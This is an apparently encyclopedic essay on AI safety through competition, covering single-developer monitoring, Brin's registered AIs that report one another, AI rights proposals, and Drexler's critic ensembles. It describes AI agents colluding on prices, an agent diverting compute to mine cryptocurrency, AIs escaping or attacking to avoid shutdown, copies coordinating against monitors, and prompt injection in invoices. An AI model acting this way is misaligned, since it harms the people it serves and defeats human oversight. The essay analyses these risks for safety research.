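# Safety through competition among AI systems, and why developers seldom adopt it

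## Control by one developer and rivalry among many systems

Safety through competition is an approach to AI safety in which several AI systems with opposed incentives check one another. They may criticise each other's work, report each other's misconduct or take over each other's tasks. The wider field of AI safety tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accidents, malicious users or goals that their makers never intended. Most work in the field relies on the company that builds a model to make it safe. Proposals for competition are few and varied. One is a training method in which two models argue opposite sides of a question. Another is a supervised market of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. Developers rarely rely on any of these, partly because the companies themselves compete with one another.

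### What one company does to control its model

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues observe in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, that most current safety methods are designed for a single powerful system. The usual approach can be called single-developer control, because the company that builds a model also specifies, trains, tests and monitors its behaviour.

Control by one developer starts with a document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes its version, the Model Spec. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, so that a few hard rules bind the model whatever a customer asks, while customers can override a larger set of defaults. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, but most of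 it explains reasons, because Anthropic hopes that a model trained on reasons will cope better with cases nobody foresaw.

Next, the developer trains the model on feedback. People or other models rate its answers, and training shifts it towards answers that rate well. Claude does some of this work at Anthropic by writing practice conversations and ranking possible responses against the constitution, and the company can train later versions on the results. Developers then test the model before release. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on the company's own automated audit of behaviour ("aligned" means, roughly, that the model does what its developer intends).

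After release, the company continues to monitor its models, often using other models of its own. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI has GPT-5.4 Thinking review its internal coding agents' sessions after they end, including the agents' internal reasoning, and refer suspicious cases to people. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it combines protections built in through training, real-time checks, monitoring, and wider access for users it trusts more.

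Neither company claims that this works perfectly. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Model Spec. The most worrying is probably that a model can produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Anthropic asks readers of its constitution to bear in mind a gap between intention and reality.

Single-developer control can also involve many models, but it differs from safety by competition in the models' incentives. Here, a model's incentive is whatever its training or scoring rewards. OpenAI's monitor and the coding agents it reviews are not in a contest where one gains when the other is exposed. They also come from the same company and may share its blind spots. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* raises a related worry that models helping to build their successors could pass on their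 blind spots, and that nobody has a good way to catch the drift.

### One payments agent, three ways to stop theft

A firm might let an AI agent pay its bills by reading invoices, comparing them with orders and sending money from the firm's account. Money could go missing because the agent diverts it, for example to a supplier that does not exist. It could also go missing through prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent follows it.

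Under single-developer control, the agent's developer writes a rule against unauthorised payments and trains the model to follow it. Testers give the model doctored invoices before release. Once the agent is in use, a monitoring model checks for odd transfers. The firm benefits from all this while doing little itself. But if the developer has overlooked a weakness, it may have done so at every step.

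A *competitive design* is a safety design in which AI systems with opposed incentives expose or block one another's bad behaviour. Here the firm would add a second agent, preferably one that runs on another company's model, and score it on the bad payments it finds. A *judge*, which can be a person or a model, decides which system is right in a dispute and so which one earns the reward. In a small firm the judge might be the head of accounts. If the second agent loses nothing for false alarms, it will do best by flagging every payment. If the head of accounts is easy to fool, both agents will do better by being persuasive than by being right.

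An *ecosystem design* sets rules for a whole population of interacting AI systems rather than relying on any one of them to behave well. Tomašev and colleagues describe most of what the payments case would need. In their design, every agent has a digital identity that can be traced to a legal owner. It also registers a role, which gives it access only to the accounts and tools the job requires. Before taking on high-stakes work, it deposits a bond, which it forfeits if an independent overseer finds malice or negligence. An automatic check compares the finished job with the contract and withholds payment if they don't match. A dishonest agent could still get into such a system, but it would have access to less money and its owner would have something to lose.

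These approaches can overlap. The Google DeepMind researchers want each agent to pass ordinary alignment and robustness standards before it may trade, so their market rules come on top of single-developer control. Because a simple program cannot judge the quality of complicated work, they propose using an AI judge from an independent body. They say this judge will itself need protection against manipulation.

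An obvious objection to both alternatives is that more agents mean more things that can break. The firm above, for example, now has a second system that can see its accounts. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) concedes much of this, since spreading capability across many agents guarantees nothing without reputation systems, protocols and rules. But it argues that agents will meet other agents anyway, so designers can only choose whether to deal with this before or after deployment. That seems right for agents that trade with strangers. It is less convincing for a firm with one agent and one bank account, where a second agent is justified only if it catches things the first developer missed.

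### Rivalry between systems and rivalry between companies

Rivalry between AI systems is a safeguard in the payments example, but rivalry between the companies that build them is more often blamed for weakening safeguards. This is usually called *race dynamics*, where each developer feels pressure to cut its safety effort because others may get ahead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts the two kinds of rivalry in separate risk categories. One covers developers or states that rush out unsafe systems for strategic or economic advantage, and the other covers what can go wrong when AI agents interact, including conflict and collusion between them.

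Either kind of rivalry can exist without the other. A single company can set two copies of its own model against each other with no competitor in sight. And ten companies can race while each of their customers depends on one agent that nothing checks. Nor does good behaviour by the systems cure the rivalry of the companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even if each AI system did what people intended, competitive incentives could lead people to hand over more and more power to AI until human feedback no longer steered society. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do any task people routinely do.)

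People still confuse the two, partly because of the word *multipolar*. It describes a world or system in which several AI systems or developers have similar strength and none can dominate the rest, but it doesn't specify whether systems or developers are meant. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses "Multipolar Strategy" for a plan for states that borrows deterrence and containment from the Cold War, and contrasts it with a "Monopoly" strategy in which one project controls advanced AI. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses "multipolarity" more loosely, for a spread of power and risk over many actors with different incentives and skills.

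Brand names also make it easy to confuse rivalry among AI systems with rivalry among companies. The AI testing firm Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street for a virtual year: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The companies themselves were not competing in the experiment, and it would still have been a contest between AI systems if all three had been copies of Claude. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* presented it as US and Chinese models behaving like villains, which can leave readers thinking of a fight between companies.

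Competition among developers and competition among AI systems also affect each other. A checker from a different company is less likely to share the faults of the model it checks, so a competitive design may work best where several strong developers survive. Tomašev and colleagues point out that safety checks take computing power and time, so safer agents may lose business to agents with fewer checks, which gives their developers a reason to drop the checks.

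### One power or several

The opposite of a multipolar world is a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify.

Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems that independent powers may never solve, such as dangerous arms races. He also warns that if a singleton goes bad, everything does, whereas in a divided world rivals limit the damage. If one state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and those who stay have a better model to copy.

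That second argument is close to the reasoning behind competitive designs, with AI systems in place of states. It also shows a limit of those designs, because an AI system that has become a singleton has no outside rival to check it. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He allowed that a good one might keep a variety of societies inside itself as a precaution, so competition could survive under a single power, but only for as long as that power permitted it.

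### Why agents collude and developers race

Early in the vending machine contest, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 a drink and immediately charged $2.14 itself. To see why, suppose there are only two machines, a drink costs $1 to stock, and 100 customers a day buy wherever the price is lower, splitting evenly when prices match. If both machines charge $2.15, each makes $57.50 a day. If one drops to $2.14, it takes all the customers and makes $114, while the other makes nothing. If both drop, each makes $57. Cutting the price by a cent is the better move whatever the other machine does, yet if both do it, both make slightly less than if they had kept the agreement. The same logic then applies to cutting the price to $2.13. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse when neither cooperates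 than when both do.

The price floor was a case of *collusion*, which in a safety design means cooperation among AI systems against the interests of the people who set them to compete. In the payments example, the two agents would collude if the checker stayed silent about theft and shared the gain. Agents can collude without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by watching the market. Knowing the rules may not do much to prevent collusion either. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law and later proposed price floors anyway. Across the runs, Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

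Those broken truces benefited anyone buying a drink. A competitive design is meant to keep AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, so that each can gain by exposing the others and no conspiracy lasts. The same structure is harmful between developers, who might all prefer to go carefully but each gain by going faster than the rest. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes this argument about states, which it says would all prefer joint restraint to a race with an uncertain winner. The argument holds only if every state takes the risk of catastrophe seriously. A state that thinks the danger is slight and the prize enormous may prefer to race.

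*Correlated error* is the tendency of different models to make the same mistakes or miss the same faults, and it can undo a competitive design even without collusion. Suppose a checker misses one theft in ten. Adding a second checker with unrelated weaknesses reduces the misses to one in a hundred, but if its weaknesses are identical, the rate stays at one in ten and the firm pays for a second checker that catches nothing new. Tomašev and colleagues likewise say that their own layers of defence provide robust protection only if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated.

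An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If a developer releases a careless agent, some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Most of the benefit also goes to others when a developer pays for a safeguard that protects everybody. An *alignment tax* is the extra cost, delay or lost capability that a safety measure imposes on whoever adopts it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) seems to give an example, in which Claude Opus 4.8 was less inclined to join price cartels than earlier Claude models and also did worse at the business. One model's results cannot show that the better conduct caused the lower earnings. The later contest is a partial counterexample, since TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds, against $8.54 from Opus 5 over six runs, and still won.

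### Degrees of adoption, and four questions

A company can "adopt" a safety design in very different senses, from a published experiment to a condition of release. Four degrees are worth separating:

1. *Research*: the company runs experiments with the design, and its products stay as they were.
2. *Training*: the design helps to shape a model that customers use.
3. *Routine monitoring*: the design runs day to day on systems at work.
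4. *Main ground for calling a system safe*: without the design, the company's argument for safety would collapse.

A company could skip a step, for instance by monitoring with a method it never uses in training. The fourth degree is by far the most demanding. Anthropic exercised single-developer control at this degree when it judged the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model "very low but not negligible". It based that judgement on its belief that the model has no dangerous goals of its own and is not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence, together with internal monitoring, security controls and alignment audits.

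Readers can compare designs that otherwise have little in common by asking who competes, who judges, what stops collusion, and who must agree before the design works.

Three models competed in Andon Labs' contest. In effect, no one judged their conduct, because every complaint to the simulated management received the same automated reply and led to no action. The only deterrent to collusion was the profit a model could make by betraying the others. The arrangement needed only Andon Labs' agreement, which is easy to get in a simulation.

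The two designs for the payments agent differ more on the last question than on any technical detail. A firm can add a rival checker to its own agent more or less by itself, if it will pay for a second model and for someone's time as judge. The other design, an identity that can be traced to a legal owner, is of little use until banks and suppliers refuse agents that lack one.

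## David Brin's proposal for rival AIs that report one another

David Brin, a science fiction writer with a doctorate in physics, proposes that every powerful AI system have its own registered identity and earn rewards for exposing other systems that misbehave. The main means of enforcement is refusal to deal with unidentified agents. Brin set out the plan in WIRED in 2023, in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, and develops it in *AIlien Minds*, a book published in March 2026 that he updates almost monthly. The plan would use competition among AI systems across a whole society, but it is still a sketch and leaves out some very important details.

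### The lesson Brin takes from history

Brin writes in WIRED that thieves, kings and feudal lords all abused their power, and that only accountability ever restrained them. Modern societies, he argues, created this accountability by flattening their hierarchies and making powerful people compete under rules in arenas such as markets, courts, science and elections. A lawyer, for example, has every reason to expose an opposing lawyer's tricks. Brin calls this *reciprocal accountability* and grants that it has always worked imperfectly.

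Brin expects the usual alternatives to his proposal to fail. In *Contemplating life* (2024), he argues that very intelligent systems governed by built-in laws will become lawyers and find the loopholes, a conclusion he reached while writing a novel set in Isaac Asimov's universe of law-abiding robots. He thinks preaching ethics has mostly influenced people who already meant to behave, and that regulators will be too slow for systems that can modify themselves in seconds. An excerpt from the book, published in Metro Silicon Valley as *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, also rules out a pause in research. Biologists paused some genetic engineering for about six months in 1975 while they agreed on safety procedures at Asilomar in California. But Brin sees in AI none of the conditions that held then, when the laboratories involved were few and well known and their governments supported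 the pause.

Brin's claim that only accountability among rivals has ever worked is hard to reconcile with Asilomar, where biologists agreed on rules together. Brin himself credits those rules with almost half a century of success. His history also leaves out the role of an authority above the competitors. Lawyers can fight each other safely because a judge presides and the state enforces the verdict. Competition and higher authority both helped restrain the powerful, but Brin's plan draws much more on competition.

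### Three formats and a fourth

Brin complains that experts nearly always picture AI in one of three forms. A few companies or governments may own the powerful systems, like feudal lords in their castles. AI may copy itself without limit and seep into every corner of the internet, like the monster in the 1958 film *The Blob*. Or a single system may rule everything, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. He associates these with feudalism, chaos and despotism, and he thinks none of them can end well. (The categories shift a little. In 2024, writing about an interview with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, Brin listed government control as a format of its own and folded Skynet into the blob.)

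Brin likes a test he credits to Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who asked how anyone could give citizenship or a vote to AI in these forms. A system controlled by a bank would presumably vote as the bank wished, and one that could copy itself endlessly would have endless votes.

Brin's fourth format consists of "discretely defined, separated individuals of relatively equal competitive strength." When a reader asked ChatGPT to summarise his book, it presented the idea of competing AIs as one of his wildest, and Brin (2026), in *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'*, replied that the idea was not even unusual. He instead regards his contribution as an account of how to make AIs want to hold each other accountable. He says this can work only by copying nature, where organisms are separate individuals and some leave more descendants than others.

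### From a registered name to a reward

Brin's proposal in WIRED begins with registering each AI system above some level of ability. The system gets an ID and a "true name", a phrase Brin takes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, so that others can trace actions to it. Brin cites the identity consultant Guy Huntington, who has worked through the case of a "MedBot" that needs patients' data and may change its functions within seconds. Such a bot must leave a trail that people or other bots can examine. Huntington assumes that a major institution would run the register. Brin doubts that regulation alone could manage this, because some countries and companies will gain by opting out.

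An ID code is also easy to forge. A blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, could help, but Brin worries that future AIs will break security that looks sound now. He therefore proposes tying identity to hardware. To be trusted, a high-level system would have to keep a "Soul Kernel" in a specific piece of memory in a specific computer. The system could still do most of its work elsewhere, using the kernel to prove its identity as a person uses a driving licence.

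Customers, companies and rival AIs could then ping the kernel, querying that machine to confirm that a particular process belongs to the registered system. A less capable AI would not need its own kernel, but a system with one would have to vouch for it.

An AI system that fails the check loses business. For example, a bank would ping a payments agent's kernel before moving money for it, and would refuse the agent if no valid answer came back. Brin likes this because refusal can spread without new legislation. A system can also lose its kernel through a legal process or because the owner of the host computer disowns it. It must then find another trusted host, return in a version that seems better, or operate as an outlaw.

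In the last step, a system that exposes misconduct and so stops some harm might be rewarded with extra memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Brin doesn't think anyone has to define misconduct in advance, and he expects the definition to change with continuing input from people. Refusing to carry an ID would be one thing worth reporting. He expects AIs to become too fast for people to catch them lying, but other AIs might keep up however clever they all became.

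### When reporting pays

Brin gives no formula, but the choice his AIs face is easy to write down. Suppose one system knows that another is stealing. Let *p* be the chance that a court upholds its report, *R* the reward, *G* what the system gains by staying silent (perhaps a share of the theft), and *L* what it loses if the accused system retaliates. It reports if

*p* × *R* > *G* + *L*

With *p* = 0.5, *R* = 100, *G* = 30 and *L* = 10, reporting is worth 50 and silence is worth 40, so the system reports. If its accomplices raise its share, *G*, to 45, silence is worth 55, so it stays silent. It would then report only if the reward exceeded 110 or the court upheld more than 55% of honest reports.

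The conspirators choose *G*, so they can offer more than the reward, *R*, if the theft is large enough. The central question in the theory of collusion is whether they can then rely on each other's silence. *R* is also a weaker incentive for a system that can take computing power, since it has less reason to earn that power by informing. According to Brin, an agent affiliated with the Chinese retailer Alibaba diverted computing power from its own training to mine cryptocurrency.

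False reports need a penalty. Suppose the court upholds one false accusation in five. An AI that accuses an innocent rival can then expect 20 from the reward and loses 10 to retaliation, for a profit of 10. If the court charges a fine, *F*, for every report it rejects, a liar pays it 80% of the time, so any fine above 12.5 makes lying unprofitable. But honest reporters also pay it when the court gets their case wrong, which at *p* = 0.5 is half the time. Without the fine, they gained only 10 more than by staying silent, so a fine of 20 would erase that gain. The fine therefore has to be between 12.5 and 20.

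If the court is slightly worse, no fine can deter liars without also silencing honest informers. When it upholds three in ten false accusations, deterring liars takes a fine of about 29, but a fine of 20 is enough to stop honest informers from reporting. Doubling the reward to 200 makes it possible again to deter only the liars, with a fine between about 72 and 120. But the reward is computing power, and one that large could soon make the successful informer much stronger than its rivals.

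### Copies, unequal rivals and a missing court

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to treat an AI as an individual with a story set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and one decision traces back to a copy of Claude that nobody will claim.

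The paper distinguishes two meanings of "identity". *Thin identity* ties an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. *Thick identity* picks out a lasting AI agent with coherent goals, so that the agent that misbehaved is the one punished. Brin's kernel could provide thin identity if somebody records who owns the host computer. But his rewards and punishments need thick identity, which a kernel doesn't provide. One system could make a hundred copies of itself, rent space on a hundred machines and register every copy. One copy could then stage an offence for another to report, or all of them could back the same false accusation. If the court struck one kernel off the register, the group's other ninety-nine would remain on it.

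A reader of Brin's blog raised a version of this worry in May 2026, asking whether an AI that doesn't run on its own hardware is an individual. Another reader answered that people don't run entirely on their own hardware either, since part of each of us lives in those who love us. Even so, a court can imprison a person and be sure that no copy remains free.

Brin wants to give AIs positive reasons to become individuals. He criticises running models on sealed, disconnected servers because this rewards escape, and the systems that escape will be the ancestors of all later ones. He may well be right about sealed servers, but it is still unclear why a group of copies would split up if it could earn more by acting together. The same update mentions models that passed on behavioural traits to new models through hidden signals in training data. Brin takes this as a sign of evolution, but it also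 means that two systems with separate kernels could share the same faults.

The WIRED essay asks for AIs of roughly equal strength, but its scheme works against this. The system that is best at catching others gains computing power, which makes it better still, and in time rivals may stop accusing it because it could retaliate. In the earlier calculation, a penalty of just over 20 from retaliation would be enough to deter the honest reporter. Human societies use antitrust law and term limits, though unevenly, to limit this kind of concentrated power, and the essay offers no equivalent for AIs.

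Brin also declines to design the court, quoting Dirty Harry's line that "A man's got to know his limitations." His modesty is reasonable, but *p*, the error rate and the fine all depend on the court. Human judges would have to understand evidence that Brin expects to be beyond them, and AI judges would need something to keep them honest. A good accuser might make judging easier by pointing to a single transfer or altered file that a slower judge can check.

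The institutions that Brin admires were made up of humans, such as lawyers and merchants, who could not duplicate themselves, were roughly matched in ability, and belonged to the public that the rules protected. AIs might police one another scrupulously and still fail to protect people. European powers, for example, kept a balance among themselves for long periods while they colonised peoples who had no place in it. Brin hopes that very intelligent systems will see a competitive order as in their own interest, since it produced the civilisation that created them. That would give them a stronger reason to restrain each other than to look after us. Brin says he doesn't know whether his plan will work, only that nothing else can.

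Whether AI systems report one another at all is a question for experiments, and Brin offers none. His case rests on analogy.

### An early argument on a forum

People had been arguing about Brin's proposal for years when he complained in 2024 that nobody in AI ever discussed it. *Mind Children*, an old post from the Foresight Institute, quotes him imagining "a great diversity of mega minds" that hold each other to account under civil rules. It credits Hans Moravec, who wrote a book also called *Mind Children*, with having the idea first.

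*Friendlier AI through politics* is a discussion of the same passage from Brin on the forum LessWrong, where participants mostly disliked his idea. One pointed out that AIs can compete politely only if something already constrains them from using force on each other. Whoever built in that constraint would have solved a good part of the safety problem before the competition began. Another participant didn't see why mutual accountability among AIs would make them care about people. Someone replied that Brin seemed to expect humans to stay useful by pointing out the machines' irrationalities. That expectation is hard to reconcile with Brin's later essay, in which he proposes using AIs as watchers because humans won't be able to keep up.

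Someone also asked what political system could make many squabbling AIs safer than one carefully built AI. The answer was "None," with the remark that one might as well ask how to walk faster than a jet plane. Another participant objected that this dismissed, without evidence, what might be the only chance of survival. There was some worry that an ecology of AIs would decay into two blocs, as American politics has. One contributor knew of no game-theoretic analysis of when people in a dispute would submit selective or false evidence, the problem that the fine in the earlier calculation is meant to solve.

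The objection about force still applies to Brin's plan in WIRED. An informer loses only 10 from retaliation if something prevents the accused system from destroying it, and competition can't be relied on to provide that protection.

### Property and contracts for AI systems

One forum participant thought friendly AI should rest on the conditions that make markets work, namely enforceable property and a sound currency. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a far more detailed case for something similar. It addresses conflict between humans and equally capable AIs whose goals people don't share.

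In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the price war between the vending machines, so both sides attack.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AIs in this position with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down or reprogram them. Likewise, the threat of losing its kernel would deter one of Brin's outlaw AIs only if it expected to keep the kernel by behaving well.

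A legal right not to be switched off does slightly better. It improves what AIs get when they obey humans who exploit them, and on the original numbers that can be enough to keep them from attacking. But this result is fragile. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 rather than 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs. Humans would then get 2,999, less than the 3,000 they'd get by leaving the AIs alone, and AIs that humans leave alone do best by attacking. AIs would also have good reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

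The paper proposes that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans might, for example, pay an AI in computing power for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each trade leaves both sides better off, and a long series of trades could be worth more than anything either side would gain by attacking. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a breach there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit. Trade doesn't remove the danger completely, and the paper says that these rights are no panacea. On the numbers above, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, so both sides can sustain peace, but it isn't the only possible outcome.

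These rights would fill several gaps in Brin's scheme. A reward of computing power is worth little to an AI if its owner can take it away, and an AI that informs on another needs some way to make people deliver what they promised. A falsely accused AI could sue its accuser, and a court could confiscate property from an AI that owned some. But the rights would not make AIs report one another, and AIs with money and enforceable contracts can pay their accomplices more, so *G* could rise along with *R*.

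To deal with the problem of copies, Arbel and colleagues, including Salib and Goldstein, propose the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and face lawsuits in its own name, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate. Any number of copies could work for one A-corp, but they would all draw on the same money and computing power. The AIs in charge would therefore have a strong reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, and A-corps whose AIs chose badly would tend to run out of resources and disappear. Because identity would belong to a pool of assets instead of a machine, a fine would hurt the whole group of copies. Someone could still set up a hundred A-corps, as people already hide behind chains of subsidiaries, but the law would at least require identifiable human owners.

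Brin hopes that refusal to deal with unregistered AI agents will spread faster than legislatures can act. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient and turn to legal mandates. They are probably right about voluntary adoption, at least at first, because the first bank to turn away unregistered agents would mainly lose customers to its competitors.

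## Eric Drexler's ensembles of competing proposers and critics

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes splitting important work among many AI systems. Some compete to suggest plans, others compete to find faults in them, and people choose which plan to follow. One company or government department could build this on its own, whereas Brin's scheme needs a register, a court and banks willing to turn customers away. But Drexler's plan relies heavily on the technical claim that the systems in a well-designed ensemble won't collude against the people using them.

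### From Minsky to language models

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, chaired Drexler's doctoral committee. The two discussed AI safety around 1990, and Minsky told Drexler to write up his ideas. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk at a London conference, Drexler (2018) called the delay that followed "decades of procrastination on something important." A footnote in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) describes the idea Minsky wanted him to publish, which was that people could get trustworthy answers about AI safety from several AI systems that nobody trusted, as long as the systems were diverse and reliably failed to cooperate.

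Drexler published parts of this in stages. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) explored safe ways to use superintelligent (far beyond human) problem-solving. One approach was to limit what each system knew and to divide broad tasks among systems with limited skills. The full argument appeared in January 2019 in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report with the same title as the talk. It described what Drexler called comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, with limits on time, resources and purpose. One of the tasks is developing new services, so the collection can become as capable as any single superintelligent agent without turning into one.

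Drexler's favourite example is translation. A system might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives to translate a book well, but it would still only turn one text into another. He doesn't think anyone should call it an agent.

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after the 2019 report. Drexler later revisited the report in light of such models and concluded that they could easily play the different roles his designs required. His subsequent essay *The Open Agency Model* uses the term "open agency" for an arrangement of diverse proposers, critics and agents. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* explains that he thinks AI agents are possible but need not be central to AI's largest effects. He expects many safety properties to come more from the design of the whole system than from the good character of its parts.

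### Who does what

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* divides a large project into four jobs. Suppose a city wants better flood defences. Several generative models compete to produce plans, such as building a barrier, installing pumps, or moving the lowest streets to higher ground. Other AI systems compete to find problems in the plans and explain the options, and the city council chooses. Specialised agents then carry out the plan in small steps, competing to do each step reliably within its budget and schedule. Separate systems check spending, deadlines and compliance with the law, and report to people, who can change the plan.

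Drexler sees no special difficulty in getting such an arrangement to accept correction, because any sensible plan includes a way to revise it. He also thinks powerful people will want to make the final choice themselves. In the 2018 talk, he imagined military commanders asking for options that balanced harm to the enemy against civilian deaths and international opinion. They would rather have a list of good options than have a machine guess what they wanted.

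This design is competitive as long as proposers and critics have opposed incentives. When a critic finds a real fault, it should gain and the proposer should lose. The 2025 essay gives no scoring rule, and choosing one is difficult. If proposers are rewarded when the council picks their plan, they will have an incentive, like the payments agents, to be persuasive rather than right. The 2019 report acknowledges that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. Critics can help by pointing out where a proposer is using persuasion, but they may also be trying to persuade the council of something.

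People also disagree about how much they need to understand of the systems' inner workings. Drexler thinks that people need to be able to interpret a proposal, but that understanding the process that produced it matters less. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* argued that a readable plan could still be deceptive and that engineers should also examine the model's internal activity while it writes the plan. A clear blueprint can still leave out a fact that would change the council's mind. Drexler's design depends on critics that are good enough to notice the omission and that report it.

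### What helps collusion and what disrupts it

The 2019 report lists five conditions that help AI systems collude and five that disrupt collusion. Drexler later added a sixth, communication. He pairs each disruptive condition with a choice he thinks engineers would make for ordinary reasons.

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Ordinary reason to choose the disruptive condition |
|---|---|---|
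| Few actors | Many actors | Several proposers give better answers |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector ruins the conspiracy | Several critics catch more bad answers |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Proposing and criticising are different jobs |
| Free communication | A few limited channels | Fewer links mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated play with visible actions | Single decisions, little visibility | A fixed model without memory gives stable results |
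| Everyone knows these facts | Systems lack shared knowledge of their situation | Each system trains on what its task needs |

Drexler has good reason to see critics and limited channels as natural choices for developers. Engineers already seek independent reviews of complicated designs and dislike components that depend on one another in unplanned ways. The other choices are less natural than he suggests. Running one good model five times is easier than buying and testing five different models, and customers often want an assistant that remembers last week's work. Large language models also all learn from much of the same text, including text about AI systems that watch one another.

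The sellers in Andon Labs' vending machine contest were few, could talk to each other and met repeatedly. They fixed prices even though they came from three different companies. Their price floors were fragile because a single defector could ruin them.

Adding actors can make collusion easier. When Drexler posted his argument on the forum LessWrong in 2022, a reader pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a larger circle makes it easier to gather enough plotters for a coup. Suppose a coup needs three willing members and each member has a 20% chance of being willing. The chance of finding at least three is about 6% in a circle of five and about 60% in a circle of fifteen. Large numbers protect the dictator only if one loyal member can stop the plot by reporting it. In Drexler's design, therefore, any single critic must be able to get a human's attention, and a majority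 vote among the critics should not be able to silence it.

Copies of one model are a particular problem because they have the same history and goals. Drexler accepts that designers may have to count several copies as one source of information. He also suggests denying copies a shared clock, so that they can't time their actions together, and rerunning a saved copy under many different conditions to see whether its answers change. These measures seem useful against copies that need to coordinate, but they do nothing about copies that make the same mistake without coordinating.

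### Five critics and a shared blind spot

Suppose that each of five critics catches 60% of the faults in a set of plans and misses 40%. If their misses are independent, the share of faults that all five miss is

0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01

so about 1% get through.

Now suppose that 20% of faults are invisible to all five critics, perhaps because the same kind of error was missing from all their training data. Each critic still catches 60% of all faults, so anyone testing the critics one at a time would see no difference. To reach 60% overall, a critic must catch three-quarters of the faults that it can see, and it misses the remaining quarter. The share that all five miss is therefore

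0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.201

or about 20%. The blind spot has made the ensemble roughly twenty times worse.

| Number of critics | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 5 | 1% | 20.1% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20.0% |

When the critics share the blind spot, going from five to ten barely reduces the number of missed faults. Adding one critic without the blind spot would help much more, even if that critic were poor overall. If this sixth critic catches only 30% of each kind of fault, the misses fall from 20% to about 14%. A team choosing critics by their individual scores would probably reject this critic, even though it would help the most.

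More critics also raise more false alarms. If each of the five independently objects to 5% of good plans, about 23% of good plans will draw at least one objection. Someone has to decide which objections to take seriously, and people who have just dismissed several bad ones may be inclined to dismiss a good one.

Drexler values diversity mainly because it makes collusion harder, but honest critics need it just as much, since similar critics can miss the same faults. Which column of the table applies depends on how often real models do this, which is an empirical question.

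### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI, replied to Drexler's 2022 post. He imagined twenty systems, all much smarter than the people who had set them against one another. His argument can be laid out in four steps:

1. All twenty systems get a better outcome by cooperating with one another than by exposing one another.
2. Each can predict how the others are likely to reason, and can cooperate if it expects enough cooperation in return.
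3. People can't predict the systems well enough to join this bargain.
4. So the systems cooperate with one another and leave people out, even if their designers believed they had made this unattractive.

The first premise doesn't require the systems to have similar goals. One participant objected that two systems with different long-term plans for the universe are natural enemies, because only one can get it. Another replied that both might prefer to get rid of humans and flip a coin for the universe, since otherwise humans might switch them both off. Yudkowsky thought that only systems with exactly opposite goals would have a firm reason to expose each other, and that nobody knows how to build such a pair with current methods.

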